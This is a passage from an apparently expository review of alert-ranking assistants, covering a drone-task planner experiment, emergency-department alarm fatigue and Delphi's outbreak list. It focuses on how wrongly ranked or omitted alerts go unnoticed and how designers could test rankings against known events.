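The difference was statistically reliable overall and in the scenes with little briefing, but not in the scenes with more briefing. Speed followed the same pattern. Participants with the planner typically responded about 0.55 seconds sooner in the scenes with little briefing, but only 0.05 seconds sooner in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

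Das and colleagues found no reliable difference in reported mental demand when people had to work out shortened alerts (p = 0.23). The planner's group rated the task slightly less demanding on average, but the confidence interval also includes a small increase.

Participants generally understood the short alerts. Their first click after an alert was correct 92.7% of the time, whereas it would have been correct 29.0% of the time if they had relied on the words alone. They did less well when one short alert covered several problems. When an alert covered two, they caught 82% of the problems, compared with 97% of those that the planner named in full.

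The planner's advantage probably came more from its choice of problems than from its shorter messages. It helped most in the ten scenes with little briefing, and in seven of those it used no shortened alerts. It skipped problems covered in the briefing and used the time for new ones. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of selection, timing and wording. A simpler assistant that gave full alerts but started with the unexpected problems might achieve much of the same gain.

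### Errors among the alerts that nobody sees

All these methods help people reach some alerts sooner by delaying or omitting others. If the ranking is wrong, an important alert ends up among those that nobody examines. In the drone experiment, the researchers knew about every problem in advance, so the problems that the assistants left out can be counted from the percentages the researchers report.

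| 70 problems across the 20 scenes | Full alerts in order | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by an alert | 40 | 52 |
| In the briefing but without an alert | 9 | 16 |
| In neither | 21 | 2 |

The planner left far fewer problems without any warning, but it relied on participants' memory for 16 problems instead of nine. That was fairly safe in the experiment, because participants had just had the briefing and the planner had an accurate record of it. Even so, their answers showed that they hadn't retained the briefing in 12% of the scenes with more briefing. An assistant in a hospital would have to guess what a nurse had noticed or remembered. If it guessed wrongly, its log would list the omitted alert as something the nurse already knew, so the mistake would look like a sensible decision.

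Responses to low-ranked alerts also slow the most when a workplace gets busier. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms in 132 seconds, and a quarter of the low-severity ones waited nearly 15 minutes or longer. They estimated that 48 more alarms an hour would add about ten seconds to the median for low-severity alarms and less than half a second for high-severity ones. This is a good way to divide attention if the severity labels are right, but a dangerous alarm mislabelled as low-severity would wait longest when the department was busiest.

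The harm from a wrong ranking also depends on whether people get another chance to notice the item. In the simulated hospital, an alarm that a nurse ignored on the watch kept sounding at the bedside, and one that a nurse silenced stayed silent for at most 15 minutes. But a small outbreak far down Delphi's list may never attract attention unless it grows. If nobody looks at it, there is no recorded decision that someone could later find to be wrong, as with unopened alerts in a security queue.

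Before Delphi built the list, people who use its data had raised the concern that an automated system would overlook their regions, as earlier methods had done by giving less weight to places with small counts. Scoring each series against its own expected value should help small counties, but the evaluation did not report how often events in small and large regions reached the reviewers. Filters can also hide regions, and reviewers used them two or three times a day, usually to select by place or data supplier.

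Having someone check a random sample of low-ranked items works poorly as a safeguard when missed events are rare. Suppose reviewers check 20 such items a day for 50 days and find nothing important in any of the 1,000. The true rate of missed events could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. That rate would mean about one missed event among 300 alarms on a hospital unit, but 15,000 among five million data points.

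For very large lists, testing the ranking on known events would be more efficient. Delphi could take past outbreaks that people discovered in other ways, run the ranking on the data available at the time, and see how far down the list each one would have been, with separate tests for small and large regions. Reviewers could also spend part of each session just below the point where they usually stop, since that is where they are most likely to miss an event because of a slightly wrong score.

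These checks matter more if designers use reviewers' responses to improve the ranking. Delphi adjusts its method about once a month, and the changes have to come from its reviewers' and engineers' experience with the system. Reviewers can easily report that a high-ranked item was useless, but they rarely learn that a low-ranked item was important. Without checks further down the list, the top could become steadily more useful while reviewers kept missing the same kinds of event. Removing reminders because staff decline them carries a similar risk.

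If an assistant leaves out problems it assumes a person already knows about, a designer could occasionally have it announce one anyway and check whether the person had already responded to it. In the drone task, each test would take three of the seven time slots in a scene, so testing would be safer in training than during work where a displaced warning could cause harm.
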